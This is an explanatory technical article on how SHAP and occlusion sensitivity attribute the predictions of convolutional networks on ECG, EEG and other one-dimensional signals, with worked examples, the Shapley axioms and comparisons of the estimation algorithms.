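# SHAP and occlusion sensitivity for explaining neural networks on one-dimensional signals

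## One-dimensional signals, convolutional networks and explanation by removal

SHAP and occlusion sensitivity explain a single prediction of a neural network. Both score the parts of an input by replacing some of them, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. Occlusion sensitivity replaces one part at a time. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, replaces many combinations of parts and averages the effects using a rule from cooperative game theory. Researchers apply both methods to heart, brain, vibration and spectral recordings, where the input is a long sequence of numbers and the network is usually convolutional. The two methods can rank the parts of the same recording differently for the same network, so users need a way to tell which ranking describes the network.

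### The signal

A one-dimensional signal is a series of values along a single axis, usually time, though in a spectrum it is wavelength or frequency. An electrocardiogram (ECG), for example, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. At 500 measurements a second, ten seconds of ECG contain 5,000 samples. A resting heart beats roughly every 0.8 seconds, so each beat spans about 400 samples. A beat appears as a low bump (the P wave) when the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike (the QRS complex) when the main chambers activate, and a broader bump (the T wave) when the main chambers recover.

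Hospitals normally record twelve leads at once, each giving the heart's voltage from a different angle. In neural network terms, each lead is a channel, a separate row of values on the same time axis, and the whole input is a grid of 12 rows by 5,000 columns. A machine with a single vibration sensor produces one channel, and a brain recording produces one per electrode. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection used in much ECG research, with 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 patients.

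### From signal to prediction

A convolutional network processes the grid with short filters, each made of a few weights, say five. At each position the network multiplies five neighbouring samples by the weights and adds the products, then moves one sample along and repeats. With the weights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a flat stretch gives 0 and a stretch that climbs by 0.1 millivolts per sample gives 1, so this filter responds to the upstroke of the spike wherever it occurs in the ten seconds. Training sets the weights. A filter keeps the same weights at every time step, which also lets a computer work on all positions in parallel (Šimić, Sabol and Veas, 2020, *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification*).

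One layer of such filters covers only a few milliseconds, so networks stack layers. Mbilinyi, Moller-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Neural Architectures for Real-Time ECG Interpretation on Limited Hardware*, describe a compact example, AttiaNet, originally built to detect weak heart contraction. Each of its six blocks applies a set of filters, rescales the results, sets negative values to zero and then applies max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window and halves the number of time steps. The table follows one lead through the six blocks, assuming that the pooling windows are two steps wide and the filters preserve the signal's length. A unit is a single value in a block's output.

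| Block | Filter length | Time steps left | Samples that affect one unit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,500 | 6 | 12 ms |
| 2 | 5 | 1,250 | 16 | 32 ms |
| 3 | 5 | 625 | 36 | 72 ms |
| 4 | 3 | 312 | 60 | 120 ms |
| 5 | 3 | 156 | 108 | 216 ms |
| 6 | 3 | 78 | 204 | 408 ms |

A unit's receptive field is the stretch of input it depends on. *InceptionTime* (2019) applies the idea to time series and links longer filters to wider fields. Without pooling, AttiaNet's six filters would cover 19 samples, since each layer adds its filter length minus one. Pooling widens the field to 204 samples, about half a heartbeat. A unit near the border of a removed stretch therefore depends on both original and replacement values.

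After the sixth block, AttiaNet combines the twelve leads with one more filter and passes the result to two fully connected layers. Every unit in these layers depends on all remaining time steps, so a beat at second nine can change how much a beat at second two counts. The fully convolutional network described in *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) instead keeps the signal at full length through three blocks of filters, averages each filter's response over the whole recording (global average pooling) and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. This score is therefore an average of local scores, one per time step, and two stretches too far apart to fall within one unit's receptive field contribute to it independently. Wide receptive fields remove that independence. *Optimizing Neural Network Scale for ECG Classification* (2023) reports that deep networks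 or long filters can stretch the field over the entire ten seconds, but that a small field already holds enough information for classifying ECGs.

The final layer returns one raw number per class, called the logit. A large positive logit is strong evidence for the class and a large negative one is strong evidence against it. When several diagnoses can hold at once, as in the ECG networks in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023), a sigmoid function turns each logit z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When exactly one class can be right, a softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. With softmax, the probability of atrial fibrillation can fall even though its logit hasn't changed, because the logit of another rhythm has risen.

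The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so confident predictions can have similar probabilities even when their logits differ widely. For a sigmoid output, the logit equals the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In an illustration from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), two cues support the same answer, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 from a logit of 0.85 would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30. Judged by probability alone, the cue would seem minor in one recording and decisive in the other.

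### Attribution maps and their uses

An attribution map scores each sample or region of a signal by how much it mattered to one prediction. The map usually has the same shape as the input, so for a twelve-lead ECG it shows when the evidence occurs and in which leads. A score is positive if the sample or region raised the output and negative if it lowered it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes heatmaps as the usual way to display these scores.

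Removal methods seldom score single samples of a signal. At 500 samples a second, each sample differs little from its neighbours, and replacing it alone tends to leave the output unchanged. The methods usually score regions, which are stretches of consecutive samples that they remove or keep as a whole. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise gives contiguous windows as the typical component for time series. Fifty regions of 100 samples (0.2 seconds) each would cover the example recording.

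Wagner, Mehari and their co-authors distinguish three uses for such maps in cardiology: side information for doctors, audits before a hospital deploys a network, and scientific discovery, in which the network serves as a proxy for relations in the data that nobody has yet described. Audits have the most obvious appeal, because a network can score well on test data by exploiting an artefact of one recording device. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, reports that physicians may hesitate to act on a prediction when they cannot rule this out. The worry is greatest for conditions that doctors do not traditionally diagnose from an ECG. One is reduced ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. It has no textbook ECG pattern to check a map against. Engineers also use the maps to reduce data. *Scaling Time Series Classification via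 XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) averages the scores over time to decide which channels to keep, or over channels to decide which time points to keep.

*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a block in conduction between the upper and main chambers, which lengthens the interval from the P wave to the spike. Researchers who find high scores on that interval tend to conclude that the network uses a clinically sensible feature, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the method that produced the scores. Even a correct map is coarse, since high scores on the T wave don't show whether its height, shape or timing mattered. After testing twelve attribution methods on ECG networks, Arends and his co-authors recommend treating the maps as exploratory.

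### Three choices behind every explanation by removal

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found that 26 existing explanation methods, including SHAP and occlusion, share one design. Each is defined by how it removes parts of the input, which model output it measures, and how it summarises the changes as scores.

A network built for 5,000 samples requires an input of that length. Cutting out 100 samples would shorten the recording and shift everything after the cut, so removal methods replace them with other values. These can be a baseline, meaning fixed values such as zeros or the average signal, or they can come from a background set of example recordings.

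Let D = {1, …, d} be the set of numbered regions, with d = 50 in the example. A coalition S is a set of regions that stay intact while replacement values fill all the others, and the value function u(S) is the network's output for the resulting input. So u(D) is the output for the original recording, u(∅) is the output when replacement values fill all ten seconds, and u(D∖{12}) is the output when they fill only the stretch from 2.2 to 2.4 seconds.

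Computing each value of u(S) takes one run of the network with a fixed baseline and 100 runs with a background set of 100 recordings. With a background set, the software copies the missing stretches from each recording in turn and averages the outputs. SHAP's definition also allows a stricter average, taken only over signals that are plausible given the intact regions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two averages agree in general only when the parts of the input are statistically independent, and neighbouring stretches of a heartbeat are not. They write that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods.

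The explained output is normally the score of one class, as a logit or a probability. For occlusion with a fixed baseline and a sigmoid output, this choice changes the size of the scores but not their order, because the region whose removal gives the lowest logit also gives the lowest probability. With SHAP, the order can change when regions interact, because SHAP averages changes from many starting points, some on the steep part of the sigmoid and some on the flat part. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows this effect across many predictions of one model, where explanations of the log-odds and of the probability rank the important features differently.

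A summary is necessary because fifty regions form 2⁵⁰ coalitions, more than 10¹⁵, which is too many to inspect u(S) for each. Occlusion uses only the intact signal and the fifty signals that lack one region, and scores region i by u(D) − u(D∖{i}), the fall in the output when that region alone is replaced. SHAP gives each region its Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders in which the regions could be added. Samek et al. therefore treat Shapley attribution as a kind of occlusion analysis with a much broader set of occlusion patterns.

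The three choices can be made independently. *Explaining by Removing*, the longer version of the work by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), combines them to build more than 60 new methods for comparison. An older method, Prediction Difference Analysis (PredDiff), takes its replacement values from data, as SHAP does, and removes one part at a time, as occlusion does.

| Method | What replaces a removed region | Output watched | How changes become a score |
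|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Remove one region from the intact signal |
| PredDiff | Values from data | Prediction | Remove one region from the intact signal |
| SHAP | Values from data | Prediction | Shapley value |

The entries are conventions, and users change them. An occlusion map can use the average signal instead of zeros, and SHAP software accepts a single all-zero recording as its background set. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) defines disagreement using the same scheme. Under this definition, once the output is fixed, two explanations can differ only in their replacement values or in how they credit interactions between parts. An occlusion map and a SHAP map of the same heartbeat can thus disagree because of the replacement values, the output or the summary. A fair comparison changes only one of these at a time.

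## The case for occlusion: remove one stretch and measure the change

Users of occlusion sensitivity defend it as a measurement. Suppose a network gives a ten-second ECG a logit of 3.1 for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Replacing the samples from 2.2 to 2.4 seconds with zeros and rerunning the network lowers the logit to 1.9. That stretch's score is the difference, 1.2, and anyone with the same network and recording can reproduce it. The calculation doesn't require a statistical model of heartbeats or a rule for dividing credit among regions.

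Samek and colleagues found occlusion the easiest to implement of the three methods they compared. It also needs no access to the network's weights, and it works on networks that have no usable gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each sample changes) or that users can reach only through an online server. A hospital could use it to probe a commercial ECG classifier whose maker discloses only the predictions. This is an advantage over gradient-based methods but not over SHAP, because some versions of SHAP also need only the outputs. The argument for occlusion over SHAP is that each occlusion score comes from a single comparison between two signals, which a user can plot side by side and inspect.

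### Grey squares on photographs

The method comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or used the surroundings. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The changed output therefore showed which class took over, which a map of scores alone would not.

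Two more photographs show why they measured the change at the output. In a picture of a car, the filter with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer picked out the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest filter responded to faces, while the output for the correct class depended on a dog. The classifier combines many filters, so one of them may respond strongly without deciding the prediction. Three photographs are too few to show how often this happens.

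### The sliding-window algorithm

A signal has one time axis, so the square used to occlude images becomes a window. The user chooses its width w, the stride s (how many samples the window moves between runs), the replacement values and the output to watch.

1. Run the network on the intact recording and store the output u(D).
2. Write the replacement values over the first w samples and run the network again.
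3. Score this window W as a = u(D) − u(D∖W), where D∖W is the recording with the samples in W replaced.
4. Restore the original samples, move the window s samples along and repeat until the windows have covered the whole recording.
5. Give each sample the average score of all the windows that covered it.

With w and s both equal to 100, the 5,000 samples of the example ECG are divided into fifty separate regions, and step 5 changes nothing. With s = 50 there are 99 overlapping windows, and nearly every sample lies in two of them. Suppose that, counting from zero, only samples 510 to 540 affect the logit, and that replacing them lowers it by 2. The windows starting at 450 and 500 both contain all of these samples, so both score 2, and every other window scores 0. After averaging, samples 500 to 549 have a score of 2, the fifty samples on either side have a score of 1, and the rest have 0.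 The overlap narrows the peak to half a window, but it also gives a score of 1 to samples that have no effect on the logit. A gentle slope in an occlusion map therefore doesn't necessarily mean that importance fades gradually.

A widely used implementation is *Occlusion* in Captum, a software library for PyTorch networks. Its default stride is one sample, which gives 4,901 windows in the example, and its default replacement value is zero. The stride may not exceed the window's width, because that would leave some samples uncovered. The last window can be shorter than the others. With w = 100 and s = 30, it starts at sample 4,920 and covers only 80 samples, so its score reflects the removal of fewer samples.

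For recordings with several channels, the user must also choose how many channels the window covers. A window 12 leads high and 100 samples wide removes a fifth of a second from the entire ECG. A window one lead high removes it from that lead and leaves the other eleven views of the same heartbeat in place, so its score will usually be smaller. Both choices are valid, but the first shows when the evidence occurs and the second shows whether the network can do without one lead at that moment. Each run also returns the outputs for all classes, so a user who stores them gets a separate map for every diagnosis from the same sweep.

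### What a single removal measures

In game theory, the difference a region makes when it joins a coalition is called its marginal contribution. Covert and colleagues describe occlusion as putting all its weight on a region's marginal contribution to the coalition of all other regions. A score of 1.2 therefore means that removing this stretch lowers the logit by 1.2 when the other 9.8 seconds are present. It does not measure how much evidence the stretch would supply alone. A score near zero means that removing the stretch barely changes the logit for this recording, perhaps because the network does not use it or because another beat carries the same evidence.

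Covert and colleagues connect this kind of test to the way people reason about causes. Someone who asks whether a driver would have got home safely by another route changes one fact and imagines the outcome. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual when the change is to remove an event. A neural network can process the altered signal, so nobody has to imagine the outcome. However, the test measures what causes the prediction, so a large score on the T wave does not directly show what causes the disease.

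Because each score comes from its own comparison with the intact signal, the scores need not add up to the effect of replacing all the regions together. Suppose three regions each add 2 to a logit that would otherwise be −3. With all three present, the logit is 3 and the probability is 0.95. Replacing any one of them lowers the logit to 1 and the probability to 0.73, a score of 0.22. The three scores add up to 0.66, but replacing all three regions together lowers the probability by 0.91. On the logit scale, the scores in this example would add up exactly, because the regions contribute independently. Logit scores also add up for distant stretches in a network that averages local scores over the recording, but not in general for networks that combine distant beats. An occlusion map should therefore not be read as percentages of the prediction.

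Occlusion shares some other properties with Shapley values. Two regions that contribute equally to every coalition receive equal scores, and a region that never changes the output scores zero. Scores are also additive across outputs, so subtracting the map for normal rhythm from the map for atrial fibrillation gives the map for the difference between the two logits, which explains why the network preferred one diagnosis to the other.

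Negative scores mark evidence against the class. Atrial fibrillation lacks regular P waves, so if a network has learned this, the P wave before a normal beat should get a negative score for atrial fibrillation. But replacing the P wave with zeros leaves a flat line, which resembles the missing P wave of atrial fibrillation, so the negative score may partly reflect the replacement.

### Direct measurement and scores that add up

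Defenders of occlusion can argue in its favor that its scores need not add up to a set total. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the background data. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, it scores each input by that input's function alone. SHAP has both properties.

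Their theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising one value raises the output. Among models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, many pairs have the same score at the same input but behave in opposite ways around it, so in the worst case the user can do no better than guess. Bilodeau and colleagues attribute this partly to completeness, which makes the scores add up to a total that has little to do with the user's question, and partly to the background data, which makes the scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the input.

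The worst case may not be typical, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and examined 20 test inputs per network. They tested whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on the images.

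They instead propose stating the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. In one calculation, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features can shift the output by more than 1%. Provided that the output never changes faster than the input, the test gives no false positives and detects over 90% of the sensitive models.

This supports the principle behind occlusion more than the sliding window itself, which Bilodeau and colleagues did not test. Their theorem does not cover occlusion, whose scores are not complete, but that does not prove that occlusion works. Replacing a T wave with zeros does not reveal whether a slightly taller T wave would raise or lower the output. An occlusion score measures exactly how the output changes under the replacement the user made, so a different question requires a different change.

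### Occlusion on recorded signals

The simplest use of occlusion on signals is to find out which of several inputs a network depends on. Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021), in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, trained three networks to estimate a patient's arterial blood pressure curve from two signals, an ECG and a photoplethysmogram (PPG), which tracks the pulse with light at the fingertip. Two were recurrent networks, which read the signal step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps; one of these also had convolutional layers. The third was a convolutional autoencoder, which compresses the signals and expands them again into the output. The researchers replaced one whole input with zeros. The table gives the average absolute error of the predicted pressure on test recordings.

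| Network | Both inputs intact | ECG replaced | PPG replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 17.63 | 18.96 | 20.01 |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 17.82 | 19.63 | 18.65 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 13.58 | 15.68 | 16.18 |

Two networks lost more accuracy without the PPG, and the mixed network lost more without the ECG. The three networks had the same task and data, so knowledge of physiology alone would not have revealed this difference. Replacing the inputs with their average values instead of zeros ranked them the same way on the test recordings. On the validation recordings, the recurrent network's two inputs appeared nearly equally important when replaced with zeros (errors of 17.42 and 17.32), but the PPG appeared more important when averages were used (16.97 and 18.05).

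Removing a window of 25, 75 or 125 samples changed the mixed network's prediction more when the window came from the PPG than from the ECG, although losing the entire ECG had hurt its accuracy more. The two results can differ because the table compares predictions with the true blood pressure, whereas the windowed test compares the network's new prediction with its old one. A network can also fill a short gap from the rest of the same signal, but not when the whole signal is gone. The windowed test ignores the direction of the change, so it cannot separate evidence for a high reading from evidence for a low one.

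Because these networks return a whole curve, Resta and colleagues could also measure how long a disturbance lasted. Replacing 0.2 seconds of the ECG with zeros disturbed the recurrent network's output for 1.5 seconds on average, but never moved the autoencoder's output beyond the threshold they had set. A stretch of the input can therefore influence the recurrent network's output long after the stretch has ended.

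In a second task, they classified single heartbeats of 187 samples as healthy or diseased and compared occlusion with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the network's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. For 68.2% of the signals, the two methods chose the same most important window or adjacent ones. How meaningful this agreement is depends on the window width, because two random choices would agree this closely about 34% of the time with eight windows of 25 samples and about 63% of the time with four windows of 50.

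Occlusion can also show which part of a waveform a network uses. Dimitrova, Kozhuharov and Petkov (2025), in *Applicability evaluation of selected xAI methods for machine learning algorithms*, examined three convolutional autoencoders that find pulses in simulated signals from a particle detector. Each pulse rises in 10 nanoseconds and decays over 300, and the networks estimate its arrival time and size. They set 18 consecutive values to zero, moved this mask along the signal and recorded the total loss, the error that training minimises. The loss rose steeply when the mask covered the arrival of a pulse and, in two of the networks, peaked again near the pulse's maximum. Masking the decay made little difference. A mask over the decay also creates abrupt edges, so edges alone are unlikely to explain the peak at the arrival.

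This result led to a more specific test, in which they hid a whole pulse and then restored it one value at a time from its arrival onwards. The best network reached its lowest loss once 18 values after the rise were visible, which is also the length of its last filter. From this they estimated that two pulses must be about 30 nanoseconds apart for the network to separate them. They judged occlusion easier to understand and more useful at that stage than the three gradient-based methods they tried. The maps were easy to judge because the pulses were simulated and had known arrival times, and few medical recordings come with that kind of information.

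Other researchers use occlusion to check an explanation produced by another method, much as Zeiler and Fergus used their grey square to confirm what their pictures of individual filters showed. In *EEGDecoder-x*, Suffian, Mammone and colleagues (2026) built a network that distinguishes Alzheimer's disease, Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (a rare and rapid form of dementia) and healthy controls from electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They used 19-electrode recordings from 36 participants, 12 in each group, cut into five-second segments. Their main maps combined gradients with the network's weights for each electrode. For comparison, they replaced one electrode's signal in one time window, for instance with its mean, and recorded how much the predicted class's score fell.

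They then ranked the 19 electrodes by each method and calculated the rank correlation for every segment, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.59 for both diseases and 0.31 for the controls. Suffian and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the greater variety of healthy brain activity. It could also arise because a gradient describes the response to a tiny change, while occlusion makes a large one. Even with a correlation of 0.59, the two maps can disagree about the most important electrode. Such a disagreement does not by itself show that the gradient map is wrong, but the occlusion score measures how far the prediction moved when that electrode's window was replaced.

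## The case for SHAP: average a stretch's contribution over many combinations

Defenders of SHAP accept that an occlusion score is an exact measurement, but object that it measures each stretch in only one context, with everything else intact. A network combines evidence from many parts of a recording, so the same stretch can add a lot when the rest is missing and little when the rest is present, or the reverse. They argue that a fair score must account for the stretch's contribution in all of these contexts.

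Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and also tested whether people share this idea of fairness. They asked participants to consider three men who together won a dollar for each question their best scorer got right. The men got five, four and no questions right, so they won $5. Without the first man they would have won $4, and without either of the others they would still have won $5. Removing one man at a time therefore credits the first with $1 and the others with nothing. The Shapley value pays them $3, $2 and nothing, because either of the first two could have won the first $4, but only the first man could have won the fifth dollar. The participants' answers agreed much better with the Shapley value than with the other methods tested. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value, raises the same question of credit inside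 a convolutional network. However, the experiment shows only what people consider fair, and a fair division of credit doesn't necessarily help anyone predict what the network will do.

### Averaging over orders

Suppose an ECG has only two regions, A and B. The network's probability of atrial fibrillation is 0.1 when replacement values fill both regions, 0.5 when only A is intact, 0.3 when only B is intact and 0.9 for the original recording. Starting from the fully replaced signal, we can restore either A first or B first.

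| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Occlusion measures each region's contribution only when that region is restored last, so it would score A at 0.6 and B at 0.4.

With d regions there are d! orders, but a region's contribution depends only on which regions came before it, not on how they were arranged. The formula therefore groups the orders by the coalition S that precedes region i:

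φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The first bracket is the weight, which is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. The regions before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. With two regions, both weights are 1/2, as in the table.

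These weights add up to the same total for every coalition size. For a recording with fifty regions, the coalition of all 49 others, the only one that occlusion uses, has a weight of 1/50. The empty coalition also has a weight of 1/50, and the roughly 63 trillion coalitions of 25 regions share 1/50 among them. On average, half of the other regions hold replacement values.

### What the axioms settle

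The formula's authority comes from a uniqueness proof in game theory. Four requirements, known as axioms, determine it completely:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to u(D) − u(∅), the difference between the output for the original recording and for the fully replaced one.
- Symmetry: two regions that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a region that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
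- Additivity: if an output is the sum of two others, each region's score for it is the sum of its scores for those two.

The two-region example shows why only one rule can satisfy all the axioms. Its four outputs break down into a starting value of 0.1, a gain of 0.4 whenever A is intact, a gain of 0.2 whenever B is intact and a further gain of 0.2 when both are. The starting value belongs to neither region. By the dummy and efficiency axioms, A and B each get the full gain that depends on them alone. By symmetry and efficiency, they split the joint gain equally. By additivity, each region's score is the sum of its shares, which is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for A and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for B. A value function for any number of regions breaks down into such pieces in exactly one way, so the axioms determine every score.

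Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a slightly different list of requirements. The important addition is consistency, which means that if a network changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the region's score must not fall. They proved that, among explanations that add up a score for each part, only Shapley values are consistent and match the network's output.

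How much this favours SHAP over occlusion depends on efficiency, since occlusion scores already satisfy the other three axioms. Covert and colleagues point out that the Banzhaf value also satisfies those three. It is a relative of the Shapley value that averages a region's contributions with equal weight on every coalition. It lacks efficiency, but when two regions are merged, the new region's score is the sum of the old ones. That is attractive for signals, where the borders between regions are often arbitrary. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary but accept that which property is better may depend on the use. Someone who wants to average over contexts therefore needs a further reason to choose SHAP over the Banzhaf value, namely that the scores should divide up the output.

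The axioms also hold for any value function u, so they don't determine how to remove a region. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender, and a baseline of zeros. A man's gender scores 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two versions of the model are equivalent. Both explanations satisfy every axiom. ECG preprocessing raises the same difficulty, because a voltage of zero means something different before and after the software subtracts the recording's average.

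The axioms also do not guarantee that the scores reveal much about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) proved that, for decision trees of unlimited size, SHAP scores for one input narrow down the predictions on other inputs no further than the prediction alone does. For trees of limited depth, the scores do narrow the possibilities. The proof concerns tabular data, so it does not directly cover convolutional networks, but it suggests that a SHAP map is more useful to someone who already knows that the network behaves simply.

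### Four algorithms under one name

With fifty regions, there are too many coalitions to evaluate, so SHAP software estimates the scores. Four algorithms are common for neural networks, and they differ enough that calling a result "a SHAP map" doesn't fully describe it.

Shapley value sampling extends the table of orders above by drawing orders at random. The software starts from a fully replaced signal, restores one region at a time, runs the network after each step and assigns the change in output to the region it has just restored. It repeats this with new orders and averages the results. The changes within one order always add up to u(D) − u(∅), so the averages do too. In the two-region example, a single order would give A either 0.4 or 0.6, so separate runs can return different maps. Using Shapley values to explain predictions predates SHAP. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software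 package for Shapley values, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with doing this first, in 2010.

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. The software draws coalitions at random, computes u(S) for each and looks for the additive model that best predicts these outputs: a constant φ₀ plus the scores of whichever regions are intact. It minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by the weight

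w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the model to match u(∅) and u(D) exactly. In the two-region example this fixes φ₀ at 0.1 and the sum of the two scores at 0.8. The coalitions with one intact region have outputs of 0.5 and 0.3, so scores of 0.4 and 0.2 would fit them perfectly, but those add up to only 0.6. Least squares spreads the missing 0.2 equally and arrives at 0.5 and 0.3, the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting always recovers them if the regression includes every coalition. With a sample of coalitions the result is an estimate, and in their tests it took fewer network runs than Shapley value sampling to reach similar accuracy.

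Both algorithms need only the network's outputs. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP need access to the inside of the network, which makes them much faster.

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that explains a prediction by comparing two runs of the network:

1. Run the network on the recording and on one background signal, and store the value of every unit in both runs.
2. Work backwards from the output. For each step that bends the signal, such as setting negative values to zero, divide the change in its output between the two runs by the change in its input. This ratio is the step's multiplier. For a filter, the multipliers are simply its weights.
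3. Multiply the multipliers along each path from the output back to an input sample, and add up all the paths that reach that sample.
4. Multiply the result by the difference between the recording and the background signal at that sample.
5. Repeat with other background signals and average the scores.

Step 5 is exact in principle because, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) notes, the Shapley values for a whole background set are the average of those for each of its members. The earlier steps are approximate because they treat each bend as a straight line between the two runs. Take a unit that doubles its first input, adds the second, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. If both inputs are 1 in the recording and 0 in the background signal, the output rises from 0 to 2, while the sum before the cut-off rises from −1 to 2. The multiplier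 is therefore 2/3, and the inputs score 1.33 and 0.67. Their Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because the second input alone leaves the output at zero. A deep network contains thousands of such units, and their errors can add up or cancel.

Lundberg and Lee state that DeepSHAP assumes independent input features and a linear network. Their original version compared the recording with a single average signal. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* rejects the single average for non-linear models and uses a set of background signals instead. Averaging over backgrounds then no longer requires a linear network, but the method still approximates each unit with a straight line.

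GradientSHAP relies on expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) presents as an extension of Integrated Gradients. For each draw, the software picks a random background signal and a random point on the straight line between it and the recording. It computes the gradient of the output at that point and multiplies it by the difference between the recording and the background signal. The scores are the averages of these products over the draws. Captum's documentation for *GradientShap* states that the method assumes the input features are independent and their effects add up. The result also depends on the number of draws, which defaults to five per recording in Captum and 200 in the SHAP library's gradient explainer.

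A point on that line mixes the recording and the background signal in the same proportion at every sample, so GradientSHAP never runs the network on a signal with one region intact and another fully replaced. For the unit described above, with zeros as background, the gradient is zero along the first third of the line and constant afterwards, which again gives 1.33 and 0.67. GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP may therefore credit an interaction between two heartbeats differently, even with the same background set.

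| Algorithm | How it estimates the scores | Needs the network's internals | Added assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | Restores regions in random orders | No | None |
| KernelSHAP | Fits a weighted regression to sampled coalitions | No | None |
| DeepSHAP | Passes differences from background signals back through the layers | Yes | Independent inputs; linear behaviour of each unit between the two runs |
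| GradientSHAP | Averages gradients at random points between background and recording | Yes | Independent inputs; effects that add up |

The last two also score every sample separately, which gives 60,000 scores for a twelve-lead ECG with 5,000 time steps. Users can add up the scores within a region, but the total generally differs from the Shapley value of the region treated as one unit, because the two calculations average over different coalitions.

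### Marginal and conditional replacement

Most implementations of these algorithms use marginal replacement: they copy the missing stretches from background recordings, whatever the intact regions contain. Conditional replacement is the stricter average, taken over plausible signals only. Writing f for the network, x_S for the intact part of the recording and X for a random recording, the two value functions are:

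- marginal: u(S) = average of f(x_S, rest of X) over all X
- conditional: u(S) = average of f(x_S, rest of X) over those X that match x_S in the intact regions

If the missing region contains a T wave, marginal replacement inserts another patient's signal from the same 0.2 seconds, which might contain a second spike. Conditional replacement inserts only waveforms that could follow this patient's own spike. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the marginal one, because the conditional average is hard to compute.

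Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal replacement is the right definition, not just an approximation to conditional replacement. A network's inputs cause its output, however they are related in the outside world, so an input's effect should be measured by setting that input without changing the distribution of the others. In their example, two inputs are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two inputs share a difference of 0.5. Marginal replacement gives all of it to the first input. Conditional replacement gives each input 0.25, because knowing the second reveals the first. The dummy axiom holds in both cases, but under conditional replacement it guarantees zero only to inputs that never change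 the value function, and an input the model ignores can still change it.

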